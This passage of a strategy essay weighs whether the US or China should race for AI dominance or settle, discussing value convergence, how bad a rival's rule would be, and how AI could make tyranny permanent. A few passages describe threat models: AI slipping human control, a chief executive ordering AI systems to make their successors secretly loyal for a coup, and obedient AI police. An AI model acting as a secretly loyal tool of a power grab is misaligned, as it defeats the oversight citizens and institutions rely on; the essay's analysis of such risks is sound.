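Rulers may be harder to satisfy, and extreme wealth could make their preferences more linear. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* explains that once people have satisfied the wants that are quickly met, they spend additional resources on whichever want takes the most to satisfy. That might be helping others, but it could equally be living for thousands more years, making copies of oneself, or owning more galaxies than a competitor. Forethought roughly estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year, so great wealth has not yet made altruism dominant.

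A state may prefer a split to a gamble even if, at the margin, it values each extra share of resources equally. Suppose 1% of resources would secure nine-tenths of what it wants, and the other tenth is an ambition fulfilled in proportion to its share. If full control is worth 1, half the resources are worth 0.95 to this state. A race with a 60% chance of winning is worth only 0.60 if defeat would leave it with nothing, because the state would be risking its basic wants for the sake of its ambition.

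But if the winner would reliably leave the loser 1%, the race is worth 0.96 and the state should prefer it. A promise to treat the loser well, like those Amodei and Aschenbrenner want the United States to make, therefore makes losing less terrible but also makes gambling more attractive to any government that still thinks it can win. No such promise protects the loser from a war or from an AI that nobody controls, and with the earlier risks of catastrophe included, 20% in a race and 10% under a deal, the deal is again worth more, at 0.86 against 0.77.

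If American and Chinese rule would lead to equally good futures, an impartial observer with linear values would care about the probability of catastrophe and not about who won. If one side's rule would lead to a far better future, the observer would want that side to race only if its chance of winning was high enough to outweigh the added risk of catastrophe. So a government can appeal to the good of humanity to justify a gamble its own citizens would refuse only if it has good reason to think its rule would be much better than its rival's.

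## Whether the values of different powers would converge

A government that expects its own rule to be much better than its rival's is usually judging by what the two powers want today, but both might come to want the same things after enough thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse set a demanding standard for such convergence, requiring most people with power to reach the correct moral view and care enough about it to act.

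Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, explains that if the values of different powers would converge, even a global dictatorship could turn out well. The dictator would work out what makes a future valuable, come to want it, and have the power to bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many people think this likely, including some who doubt that there are objective moral truths. The dictator would need an unusual motive, which is to want whatever is best, even if that means abandoning a lifelong cause. A leader who would still want to spread democracy after learning that something else was better does not have this motive.

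Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence of this kind is unlikely. MacAskill's best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will on average achieve 5–10% of its potential value.

### Reasons to expect agreement

The values of different powers might converge because nearly everyone already values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes stem from disagreements about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. Forethought replies that people agree on health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both build hospitals. But with far better technology, the person who values only pleasure might aim for lives of unbroken bliss in which people had few desires left, which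 the other might consider nearly worthless.

Some of today's agreement about values also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, while the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A state that had won a decisive strategic advantage would face no such pressure.

Present closeness between people's moral views is weak evidence of future agreement, because people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. If each person's views drift at random, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of the amount of reflection, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. But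 this model assumes that nothing draws their views together, which somebody who expects convergence would deny, so it doesn't show that people will drift apart.

Moral progress is another reason for hope. Over the last few centuries many societies have abolished slavery and extended rights to women, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. If people made this progress because they became wiser, still wiser people should make more. However, anyone raised with modern values will tend to see history as an improvement. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case the trend could end once human labour has no economic value. And much past progress came from victims who organised and protested. Chickens in factory farms cannot do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

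Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual and logical mistakes and show them how their views might change over millions of years of thought. But two people with different intuitions and different ideas about how to reflect might reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Many people would not want the advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. A ruling party whose authority rests on a doctrine has even more reason to avoid asking whether that doctrine is wrong.

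Very rational thinkers might instead treat their own moral intuitions as weak evidence and defer to everyone's pooled judgement. They could then act alike even if their intuitions differed. Rival governments would first have to agree on whose judgements to pool, and a government that expected to be outnumbered could refuse.

Abundance need not make people generous, but altruists might still gain influence through patience. People who care about future generations tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth could grow. Forethought points out that misguided ideologues can be equally patient, and that saving takes time. If the great powers divide the future within a few decades of building AGI, patient people will not have had long enough to become rich.

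### If there are moral truths, and if there are none

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If it is correct, shared moral beliefs are more likely, because there are truths for everyone to discover. But those truths might be strange and unwelcome. If believing that an act is wrong automatically makes people less willing to do it, they may avoid learning whether it is wrong. If the belief does not automatically have this effect, they may learn that the act is wrong and do it anyway. For example, some people avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity, while others accept the duty but keep their money.

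If anti-realism is correct, there are no objective moral truths, so the most a person can hope for is that others will come to want what he or she would want after reflection. Forethought sees little reason to expect this, because ethics leaves so many details open. Even two people who agreed that the best future contains as much pleasure as possible would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. They might also reflect in different ways, with one giving up any intuition that conflicts with a simple theory and the other giving up the theory.

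Some readers replied that they expect to end up wanting other people's desires to be satisfied, especially those of people similar to them. That would produce a kind of agreement that doesn't depend on moral truth. Forethought compares this expectation to a six-year-old's confidence in staying best friends with a classmate forever, since both people could change beyond recognition.

These arguments are strongest against the hope that everyone will agree on the best possible future, but a government may be content with much less. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes several coherent ways to be satisfied with a future that other people mostly control. One is to want only that one's own part of the world goes well and that the rest avoids anything morally repugnant. A government with this attitude needs its rival only to leave it alone and accept a short list of prohibitions,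 perhaps on slavery and torture, which is much more plausible than the two sharing ideals.

### What surveys of values show

The World Values Survey has collected people's views on family, religion, politics and tolerance since 1981, and has covered about 100 countries. As countries industrialise and then come to depend on knowledge-based work, their people tend to become less traditional and to care more about self-expression. The survey team's explanation, as summarised by Democracy Digest, is that people everywhere want free choice, but those who grow up unsure of surviving put security first. If this fully explained the differences in values, countries that became equally rich and safe should come to hold similar ones.

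The evidence for a worldwide trend towards agreement is weak. Forethought cites a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev that found countries' values had moved apart, but cautions that changes in values are hard to measure. Jackson and Medvedev used survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected in seven waves between 1981 and 2022. They calculated each country's average answer to 40 questions that appeared in every wave, then measured how widely the averages were spread in each wave.

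The spread between countries' answers grew for 27 of the 40 survey questions. It grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience, rising by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest figures, the shares were 18% and 49%. However, neighbouring countries became more alike, and most of the worldwide divergence happened in the earlier waves, before the spread levelled off.

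The values of two societies can move in the same direction even as the gap between them widens. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and about 2020, from $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. These figures don't show whether Hong Kong is following the same path more slowly or will stop well short of Canada.

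Researchers also disagree about whether the answers are comparable across countries. People in two countries might understand "justifiable" differently, so the same number could reflect different attitudes. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) criticises Welzel and colleagues' argument that it matters little whether a scale passes the standard tests for working the same way everywhere.

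Even perfectly comparable answers would describe what people think now, mostly without much reflection. They would not show what people would think after hearing the best arguments on every side, or whether they would act on it. Questions about divorce and obedience also don't cover the issues that might matter most after AGI, such as the treatment of digital minds, on which many people have no opinion yet. And surveys count ordinary citizens, while a few leaders might make the decisions. The findings do show that four decades of trade, travel and rising incomes were not enough to bring national values together. They also show how far apart people would be when they began to reflect, which matters a great deal if anti-realists are right that the end point depends on the starting point. A better test would be to have people from rival countries study and debate a moral question for months,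 then check whether their answers had moved closer together.

### Who would converge with whom

Forethought distinguishes three possibilities. Perhaps almost nobody would converge with anyone who started with different preferences. Perhaps humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Or perhaps many kinds of mind would converge, including a good share of humans, aliens and AIs.

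Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence among humans alone is the least likely of the three possibilities, though many people favour it. If a near-best future is a narrow target, the preferences humans share are too vague to lead them all to it. Something outside human nature would have to lead them there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, or a quality in good experiences that makes anyone who has them recognise their value. Either would probably lead other kinds of mind there as well.

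The same reasoning counts against the belief, convenient for an advocate of racing, that a nation's people would converge with one another but not with its rival's people. Shared nationality is a weaker bond than shared humanity. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement among citizens grew in some countries and shrank in others, with no general trend towards agreement. Fellow citizens share institutions, which might lead them to reflect in similar ways. But if institutions are what matter, a rival country that adopted the same ones could converge too.

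AI offers some early evidence about minds unlike ours. In *Dialogue*, a discussion with the AI researcher known as Davidad, one participant argues that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models went from reflecting human values to understanding what it means to be good. If so, it is more plausible that many kinds of mind would converge on similar values. But these models learned from human writing, so they may have absorbed a human concept rather than discovered one that aliens would also find. They could also understand goodness without caring about it.

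In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines where distrust of other minds leads. He starts from a worry, associated with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI with slightly wrong goals might create a future that humans consider worthless. In the usual example, it turns everything into paper clips. The worry arises because two goals can recommend the same actions in everyday life but very different ones when pursued with enormous power. Carlsmith observes that this argument is not limited to AI. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, agree about most charities with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. But with unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it.

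Carlsmith calls the belief that humans would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Without it, a person who follows the argument through would trust nobody else with the future, and not even their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, because he thinks a great many humans would do far better than paper clips. He suggests that the danger comes largely from imagining anyone with total power. People have lived together without identical values partly because none of them could impose their own on everyone else. He adds that a balance of power is not enough, because people with good values need enough power to protect what they care about.

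One commenter on his essay doubts that so much is lost when other people have different values. If it were, population growth would harm everyone already alive by reducing their share of power, yet few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion. This is a fair point about people who trade and live under common laws, but it is less reassuring about a rival that could take everything.

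### From disagreement to seeking power

If nobody's values converge and only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, a future controlled by anyone else will lose most of its possible value by your own standards. Forethought gives an example in which the obvious response, seeking as much power as possible, still gains very little. Suppose you hold a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be worth one hundred-millionth of what it would be if you controlled everything. If you spend your life seeking power and multiply your share by 100, the future's value rises only to one-millionth of that amount.

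Now suppose that many minds converge, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that the future will achieve 10% of its potential if it does. Raising the chance of survival by just one in 100,000 would also gain a millionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think someone who worked on the problem for a lifetime could do better than that. So unless the two possibilities differ greatly in likelihood, people should act mainly as if convergence were possible, because they can do more good if it is. MacAskill also has a more personal reason, which is that he would care less about how distant galaxies are used if nobody's values converged.

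The numerical reply makes an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, but a great power might gain a lot from a much smaller multiple. A state with a quarter of the world's power could only quadruple it, but that would add the remaining three-quarters, whereas the individual in the example would still have only a ten-millionth after a hundredfold increase. The reply therefore does not carry over directly to a state that could win.

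In the previous section's example, the linear state has a 60% chance of winning a race, is offered half in a deal, and faces a 20% risk of catastrophe in a race and 10% under a deal. If values don't converge and the rival's rule is worth nothing to the state, racing is better by 0.03. If values converge so completely that any future that avoids catastrophe is worth 1, racing is worse by 0.10. The state should then race only if it thinks convergence is less than about 23% likely. But if convergence would produce a future worth only 0.1, as in Forethought's example, racing is worse by only 0.01, and the state should race unless it thinks convergence is more than 75% likely.

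These figures assume that the state's own victory would be worth 1, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that nobody's values converge. A state is made up of people who disagree, and its future leaders may want different things. The calculation therefore suits a ruler who expects to decide personally what the future is for. If victory were worth only 0.1 to an ordinary citizen, racing would gain them only 0.003. With a converged future worth 0.1, the citizen should oppose the race if convergence is more than about 23% likely.

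Forethought gives further reasons against seeking power that apply to states as well as individuals. Others resist those who try to take a larger share, and are more willing to help those who increase the total. Someone would also favour increasing the total if they did not know which party they would be. And people who gain power often use it differently from how they intended.

MacAskill also offers an argument for concentrating power. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five scores between 0 and 1, each for a separate problem, so that failing at one ruins everything. If the scores are independent and every value is equally likely, the average product is 1/32. If a single ruler handles all five problems equally well, so that the scores are always the same, the average is 1/6. He finds this intriguing but wants to treat it with care, given the terrible record of centralised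 power.

If the values of different powers would largely converge on reflection, safety matters more than who wins. A state should then prefer to lose if its own hurried project were more likely to end in catastrophe than its rival's careful one, provided the rival would keep reflecting on its values after winning. A settlement may make continued reflection more likely, because people with different views keep enough power to argue with one another.

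The table combines convergence with value curvature. It assumes that racing is riskier than a deal and that the deal would hold.

| | Low convergence | High convergence |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear value** | Dominance, if the chance of winning exceeds the share on offer by enough to justify the extra risk. Most of what the rival controls is lost value. | Settlement, because it is safer. The rival's share is worth nearly as much as the state's own. |
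| **Concave value** | Settlement, unless the state is very likely to win or the share on offer is very small. A secure share provides most of what the state wants. | Settlement, even with a small share. The state needs little for itself, and the rival will use the rest well. |

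## How much worse a rival's future would be

A state that doubts that its values and its rival's will ever converge still has to judge how bad the rival's rule would be. Many American advocates of racing treat the answer as obvious. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is Chinese global dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That ranks Chinese dominance as a greater risk than humans losing control of AI, which makes sense only if Chinese rule would be nearly as bad as extinction or if losing control is very unlikely.

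In the LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked whether anyone had justified the belief that AGI controlled by the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than AGI controlled by the US government. Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, accepted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve whichever government built it, but still did not find it obvious that a foreigner should prefer the American one.

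How much worse a rival's future would be depends on how well ordinary people would live, how the winner would treat minorities and non-human minds, whether moral ideas could still change, and how many people would hold power. It also depends on whether the winner would keep control of its AI. That risk is best kept separate from v, the value of a future the rival does control, on a scale where one's own control is 1 and extinction is 0. If China would win a race but had a 30% chance of losing control of its AI along the way, defeat would be worth 0.7v to the United States.

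### Ordinary lives

Delaney (2025) makes the fullest attempt at an answer in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* Delaney, who is not American, judges futures mainly by how well the people in them live. He expects average welfare under the Chinese Communist Party to be fairly high. Governments repress people partly because they fear losing power, so a party that everyone knew to be unbeatable might tolerate more dissent. Central planning has worked badly partly because planners could not process enough information. Superintelligence might fix that, or at least prevent blunders like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrialisation campaign.

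Delaney is not confident about the first of these arguments. Authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed even when secure, and freedom to speak is worth less when speech cannot change anything. He also acknowledges that a rival's future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.

Life satisfaction in China today gives his forecast some support. One of his readers compared scores in the World Happiness Report, where China gets 5.9, close to South Korea and Malaysia at about 6.0 but well below Taiwan at 6.7. Another pointed out that China came first in a 2023 Ipsos survey, but that survey was online and so missed much of the poorer half of the population.

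These scores describe a state that still needs its people to work and fight. Delaney worries that once AI does both, a government that cannot lose an election will have less reason to look after them. He thinks the Party would probably share the benefits anyway, but he would be more surprised if the United States let its people become very poor than if the Party did.

Some who replied to Tomás B. expected the opposite, because the gains from American growth have gone largely to the rich while China's leaders profess equality. Jackson Wagner answered that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry, whereas American voters would have several chances to demand a basic income as their jobs disappeared. Both sides extrapolate from economies where redistribution is expensive. If AI made it nearly free, minimal generosity would be enough, as Bostrom and colleagues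 argued, so the two countries probably differ least on this point.

### Minorities, animals and digital minds

Delaney gives little weight in the very long run to China's treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans, a common reason to fear a Chinese victory. He expects nearly everyone in a future run by the Party to be culturally Han Chinese, either because the state would assimilate minorities, perhaps brutally, or because minorities would be a tiny part of a population spread across space. Persecution in this century would then affect very few of the trillions who might ever live.

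This reasoning works only for someone who adds up welfare and does not mind how the population came to be so uniform. It also looks different from outside China, since Han Chinese are about a sixth of humanity. If China ruled the world, most people alive at the time would belong to minorities, and Xinjiang would be evidence about how their new government might treat them. But the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that China has concentrated on assimilating people in territories it claims historically, such as Hong Kong and Taiwan, so its ambitions may be easier to satisfy than those of the Nazis or ISIS. It is much less certain that those ambitions would stay limited if nobody could resist.

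Non-human minds could matter more than any human minority if they came to outnumber people. Delaney thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, though he adds that American factory farming is awful too. The evidence is thin, and none of it shows how China or the United States would treat digital minds. In the discussion Tomás B. started, one participant wrote that China had practically no concept of animal welfare. Another replied that Buddhism has long treated animals as sentient and that 14% of Chinese people are vegetarian, compared with 4% of Americans. The first participant could find a figure of only 5% for China. A reader of Delaney's essay suggested that China might switch to meat substitutes sooner if they became cheaper, because they are less of a political issue there.

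### Room for moral change

Delaney expects the largest loss to come from slower moral progress. He thinks the best futures would probably be very different from today's world, and that reaching them would require new moral ideas. His impression is that most of the recent expansion of moral concern, to peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future people, began in the West. If there are moral truths still to find, an open society with many competing views is more likely to find them than one with an official doctrine. A future in which everyone was comfortable but nobody could question the Party's values might therefore miss nearly all of the value that was possible.

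Readers questioned how Delaney measured progress. He had counted it against China that the schools of thought he likes best, such as utilitarianism and effective altruism, are more prominent in the West. But a Western philosopher would probably favour Western schools whether or not they were right. One reader mentioned Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that judged actions by their consequences and stressed human equality long before utilitarianism existed. Delaney also cited a ranking in which Chinese people gave 0.03% of GDP to charity and Americans 1.44%, but he put little weight on it. A reader explained that many people in China expect families or the government to do what charities do elsewhere.

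The argument about institutions is stronger than the one about culture. Taiwan shares much of mainland China's heritage, but Delaney judges it far more liberal, pluralistic and morally innovative. He concludes that the problem is the system the Party has imposed, not "Chinese values". Taiwan is a single case, and it also differs from the mainland in its wealth and its long dependence on American protection. But if Delaney is right, a change in China's institutions could raise v a great deal, and the United States could lose its advantage if its own institutions decayed.

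One reader thought Delaney was treating the Party as unchanging, even though its leaders' outlook had changed greatly several times in a century. Delaney replied that superintelligence could make such changes much rarer by helping rulers lock in their values.

### A survey about hell

Another reader of the essay argued that the West also has more of the worst moral ideas, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. Most American adults believe in hell, according to Pew Research Center's *Views on the afterlife* (2021). If a ruler with superintelligence tried to build a hell, the result would be far worse than extinction, and v would be below 0.

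A co-author of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* replied with survey results that pointed the other way. About 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with about 10–14% of Americans. The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. One question asked whether, if hell did not exist, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two others asked about building a system that would make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. To count as consistent, a respondent had to agree with such a statement, separately choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved it.

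The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also asked what percentage of people deserve extremely happy lives and what percentage deserve unbearable pain forever, and excluded anyone whose two answers totaled more than 110%. This left 1,084 respondents. A stricter sample of 748 gave similar but slightly less punitive results.

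The reader who had raised the subject then noticed a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. The researchers explained that this table included nearly everyone they had surveyed. Among Chinese respondents who passed the checks, a quarter put the figure at 10% or more. The reader replied that if careless respondents had distorted the Chinese results so badly, the filtered results were probably less reliable too.

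The researchers replied that removing every attention check hardly changed their main results, because somebody answering at random would rarely qualify. A random respondent would indeed qualify only about 4% of the time, by agreeing with the statement about hell (three chances in seven) and choosing "forever" (one in eleven). People who agree with whatever statement a survey gives them are a bigger worry. Between 51% and 57% of respondents in China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey agreed with the statement about hell, whether or not they also chose "forever", compared with 18–20% in the United States and Britain.

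Another weakness of the comparison between countries is that the researchers recruited American and British respondents through one online platform, Prolific, and the others through another, Positly. The platform alone can make a large difference, since 39% of the Americans on Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of a sample of Americans on Positly. A gap of a few percentage points between China and the United States could easily come from differences in who signs up for paid surveys. The gap is less troubling than the fact that about a tenth or more of the respondents in both countries endorsed eternal torture.

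Even that may be weak evidence of what anyone would do. Many respondents probably wanted to express disgust at evil people and weren't thinking about building a hell. Most Christians and Muslims who believe in hell also think only God may judge, and would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy.

### Who would command the AI

Surveys and cultural comparisons matter much less if a handful of people give the AI its orders. One of Delaney's readers thought the comparison should start from concentrated power and be based on how the people holding it prefer to work out what to do. A leader of either country who sought wisdom and invited criticism might produce a good future.

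Such concentration could happen in a democracy too. In the discussion Tomás B. started, a participant called sanyer argued that whoever controlled superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would destroy the checks and balances that make it a democracy. Another participant replied that a coup by an AI company would need many researchers to keep a conspiracy secret. Sanyer answered that a chief executive would need few human accomplices if AI systems did the research, because the executive could order those systems to make their successors secretly loyal.

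The United States starts with more protection. Erich Grunewald pointed to voters, courts, a free press and independent organisations, which could resist somebody who tried to seize power with early AGI. It is unclear how much longer they will be able to do so. Thane Ruthenis argued that earlier administrations might have kept behaving democratically out of inertia even with overwhelming power, but that the present one is much more willing to push the boundaries of what is allowed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says the United States is especially exposed to AI-enabled coups because a few companies there have the most advanced systems. Amodei has urged democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, The Decoder reports in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

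Delaney agrees that American democracy could decline further and that AI could make this worse. He replies that a country that might become autocratic is still better than one that already is. This is a reason to prefer an American victory, but the preference should be weaker than if American democracy were safe. Suppose a future under a liberal democracy is worth 100 and one under any autocracy is worth 40. If China were certain to remain autocratic and the United States were certain to remain democratic, v would be 0.4 for an American. If the United States had a 30% chance of becoming an autocracy after winning, an American victory would be worth 82, and v would rise to about 0.49. At 60%, v would be about 0.63.

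### Which country would keep control of its AI

Most of those who prefer an American lead also expect American developers to be more careful. Wagner asked where to find Chinese equivalents of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or of the employees who have resigned from OpenAI over safety. Mitchell Porter answered with a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, which found that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, though the field is less prominent in China than in the West. Delaney adds that China could probably gain only a narrow lead, while the United States might build one long enough to use part of it for safety work.

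Tests of individual models have not settled the matter. One participant cited results from the technology company Cisco, in which DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of a set of harmful requests. But Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to block 96% of them and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to block 86%, so Llama's result was closer to the Chinese model's than to the other American model's. These models are now old, and refusing harmful requests is different from staying under human control.

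An essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026 argued that the Party might be quicker to stop a dangerous AI because it is so protective of its power. A government that tolerates no rival organisation has every reason to see a superintelligence with its own goals as an invader. The essayist noted that China had turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted its ban on selling them, and had publicised court rulings that protected workers from replacement by AI. One would not expect either from a government determined to win no matter what, although China may only have refused the chips to help its own chipmakers. According to one of Delaney's readers, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in an interview that he had met a member of the Politburo who took the danger of AI takeover very seriously, and that he thought China was more likely than the United States to act on it.

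A government that wants to stop a runaway AI first has to hear about it. The June essay compares the problem to Chernobyl. A Chinese official who found a problem might keep quiet to avoid blame, and an engineer who warned the public would risk punishment, so any warning would have to go up through the Party. Grunewald also expects the world to learn less about accidents in China, and cites the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. An American engineer can go to a newspaper, but may then have to persuade a government that does not want to slow down.

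The American government has also shown that it will step in. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos led the White House to create what ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* calls a licensing regime in all but name for the most advanced models. Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a comparable model before the end of 2026. ChinaTalk asks whether Xi would license such a model, lock it down or let it spread. His choice would be much better evidence of how cautious the Party is than reasoning about its motives.

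### The view from Beijing and from third countries

Party leaders and ordinary Chinese citizens would probably score an American victory very differently. The leaders could lose their offices and perhaps their freedom, so they might put v near 0 even if they expected the Chinese people to live well afterward. A citizen who cared mostly about prosperity might put v much higher, while one who cared about national independence might not. Since the leaders would make the decision, their score would shape how China races or bargains.

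A participant called Ben described another way an American victory might look threatening. He imagined a Chinese AI that considered Confucian thought best for China and was content to let foreigners keep their inferior ideas as long as they posed no threat. An American AI might consider democracy right for everyone, and so see any undemocratic country as a problem to solve. Ben much prefers the American ideals, but thinks that believing them universal makes world domination by one power more likely. This is a Westerner's guess at Chinese thinking, and China's record in Tibet and Xinjiang shows that the Party doesn't let everyone live as they choose. Still, a Chinese official who had read American plans to use AI to spread democracy might reach the same conclusion.

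Citizens of other countries would have no vote in either Washington or Beijing. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that they and Americans should therefore judge a state by its aggression abroad rather than by autocracy at home. The essay points out that Amodei himself says the Chinese people are most likely to suffer from the Party's use of AI for repression.

By that test, the United States looks less benign than its domestic institutions suggest. It backed coups against elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* added the 1965–66 massacres in Indonesia, in which between 500,000 and a million people died while Western powers gave encouragement and intelligence. The essay attributes less than 3% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to democracies and 60% to totalitarian regimes. This is a strong argument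 for democracy, but the figures classify deaths by the type of regime that did the killing, so they miss much of the help others gave. The test of aggression also has a weakness, because a state restrained by stronger rivals may behave quite differently once it has none.

The June essay cites a Gallup poll in which global opinion of both countries was negative on balance. Someone in Jakarta or São Paulo might reasonably think that a future dominated by one country would be about as good as a future dominated by the other, and that both would be worse than one in which neither could dictate terms.

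### From these answers to a number

Delaney expects a future under the Party to miss most of what is possible, but this does not by itself put v near 0, because an American future might miss most of it too. If China would achieve 1% of the possible value and the United States 10%, v is 0.1. If the United States would achieve only 2%, v is 0.5, even though China's future is as good as before. Establishing a low v therefore requires a convincing case that the Party would waste the universe's potential and an equally convincing case that America would not.

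| v | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Near 1 | The winner's nationality matters little, because a few leaders or the AI itself would shape the future, or because the American winner would stop being democratic |
| About 0.5 | Most people would live well under either power, but the rival would allow less freedom and slower moral progress |
| Near 0 | Almost all value depends on moral discoveries that one's own society would make and act on, and the rival's would not |
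| Below 0 | The rival would use AI to cause suffering on a vast scale |

People who agree on the facts can still choose different rows. Someone who thinks a good future mainly means everyone is healthy, safe and free from want could accept all of Delaney's forecasts and put v at 0.9. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that people should not care much whether a company, the American government or the Party controls the arrival of superintelligence. Delaney disagrees because he thinks they differ in how likely they are to pursue moral reflection. He is fairly confident that an American-led future would be better by his own values but "quite uncertain" how much better, and he calls each of his arguments fuzzy.

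That uncertainty is large enough to change what a state should do. In the earlier example with a riskier race, a state with linear values switched from racing to settling when v passed about 0.23, and serious people's estimates of v fall on both sides of that threshold. A small chance of a monstrous outcome makes v even harder to estimate. Suppose a government expects its rival's future to be worth 0.5, but sees some chance that it would be worth −4, four times as bad as its own victory would be good. If that chance is 5%, v averages about 0.28 and the state should settle, but if it is 10%, v averages 0.05 and the state should race. A government cannot determine from surveys or historical comparisons which of those two probabilities is right.

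## Fear of an adversary's permanent rule as a reason to seek dominance

Cautious governments usually avoid gambles. A government with diminishing returns to control prefers a secure half of the future to a gamble on all of it, but only because the half is secure. If it expects an agreement to collapse, it may see the agreement as the gamble. A government that fears an adversary's permanent rule most may then seek dominance for the same reason a household buys fire insurance. It accepts some losses, and perhaps more danger of other kinds, to make one disaster less likely.

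In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the disaster that many advocates of racing fear. He expects powerful AI to let autocracies repress their own people more thoroughly and to let a leading state overpower countries without equivalent systems. He writes that the two together could lead to a "global totalitarian dictatorship". Countries have recovered from most defeats in history, so the argument for racing depends heavily on this defeat being permanent.

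### Why earlier tyrannies ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues that totalitarian regimes were short-lived mostly by luck rather than by nature. These regimes, like those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, tried to remake human behaviour and control nearly every part of life. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died and were secure even while millions of their people starved. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

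The leaders changed. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that got out of control. Caplan thinks the Soviet Union could have survived if the Politburo had considered only hardliners for the top job.

He believes successors softened largely because they could see that people in free countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea does, but it stops learning from others and may become weak enough to conquer. If no free country remained, the regime could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone, and its future leaders would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible.

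### How AI could make rule permanent

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression. The obedient AI police and soldiers described earlier would end that dependence and remove most of the danger of a coup. This might matter more to an ordinary dictator than to one like Stalin, who had little trouble finding people to do the work.

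Caplan doubts that closer surveillance of the public would make totalitarian rule last longer, because Stalin's successors kept the country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to the regime came from party members who hid their doubts, but AI might find them. Amodei imagines a system that reads the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who have never openly criticised it. *Situational Awareness*, by Aschenbrenner, adds near-perfect lie detection. A party with such tools could screen every candidate for promotion and stop a future Gorbachev decades before he reached the top.

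An adversary's regime might also never need to replace its leader. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Caplan similarly thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if life extension had kept them in peak condition.

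A ruler could also stop people from changing their minds. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, so a zealot could make his faith unshakeable. A government that designed its citizens, whether digital or biological, could make them love the regime, so it wouldn't need to watch or frighten them.

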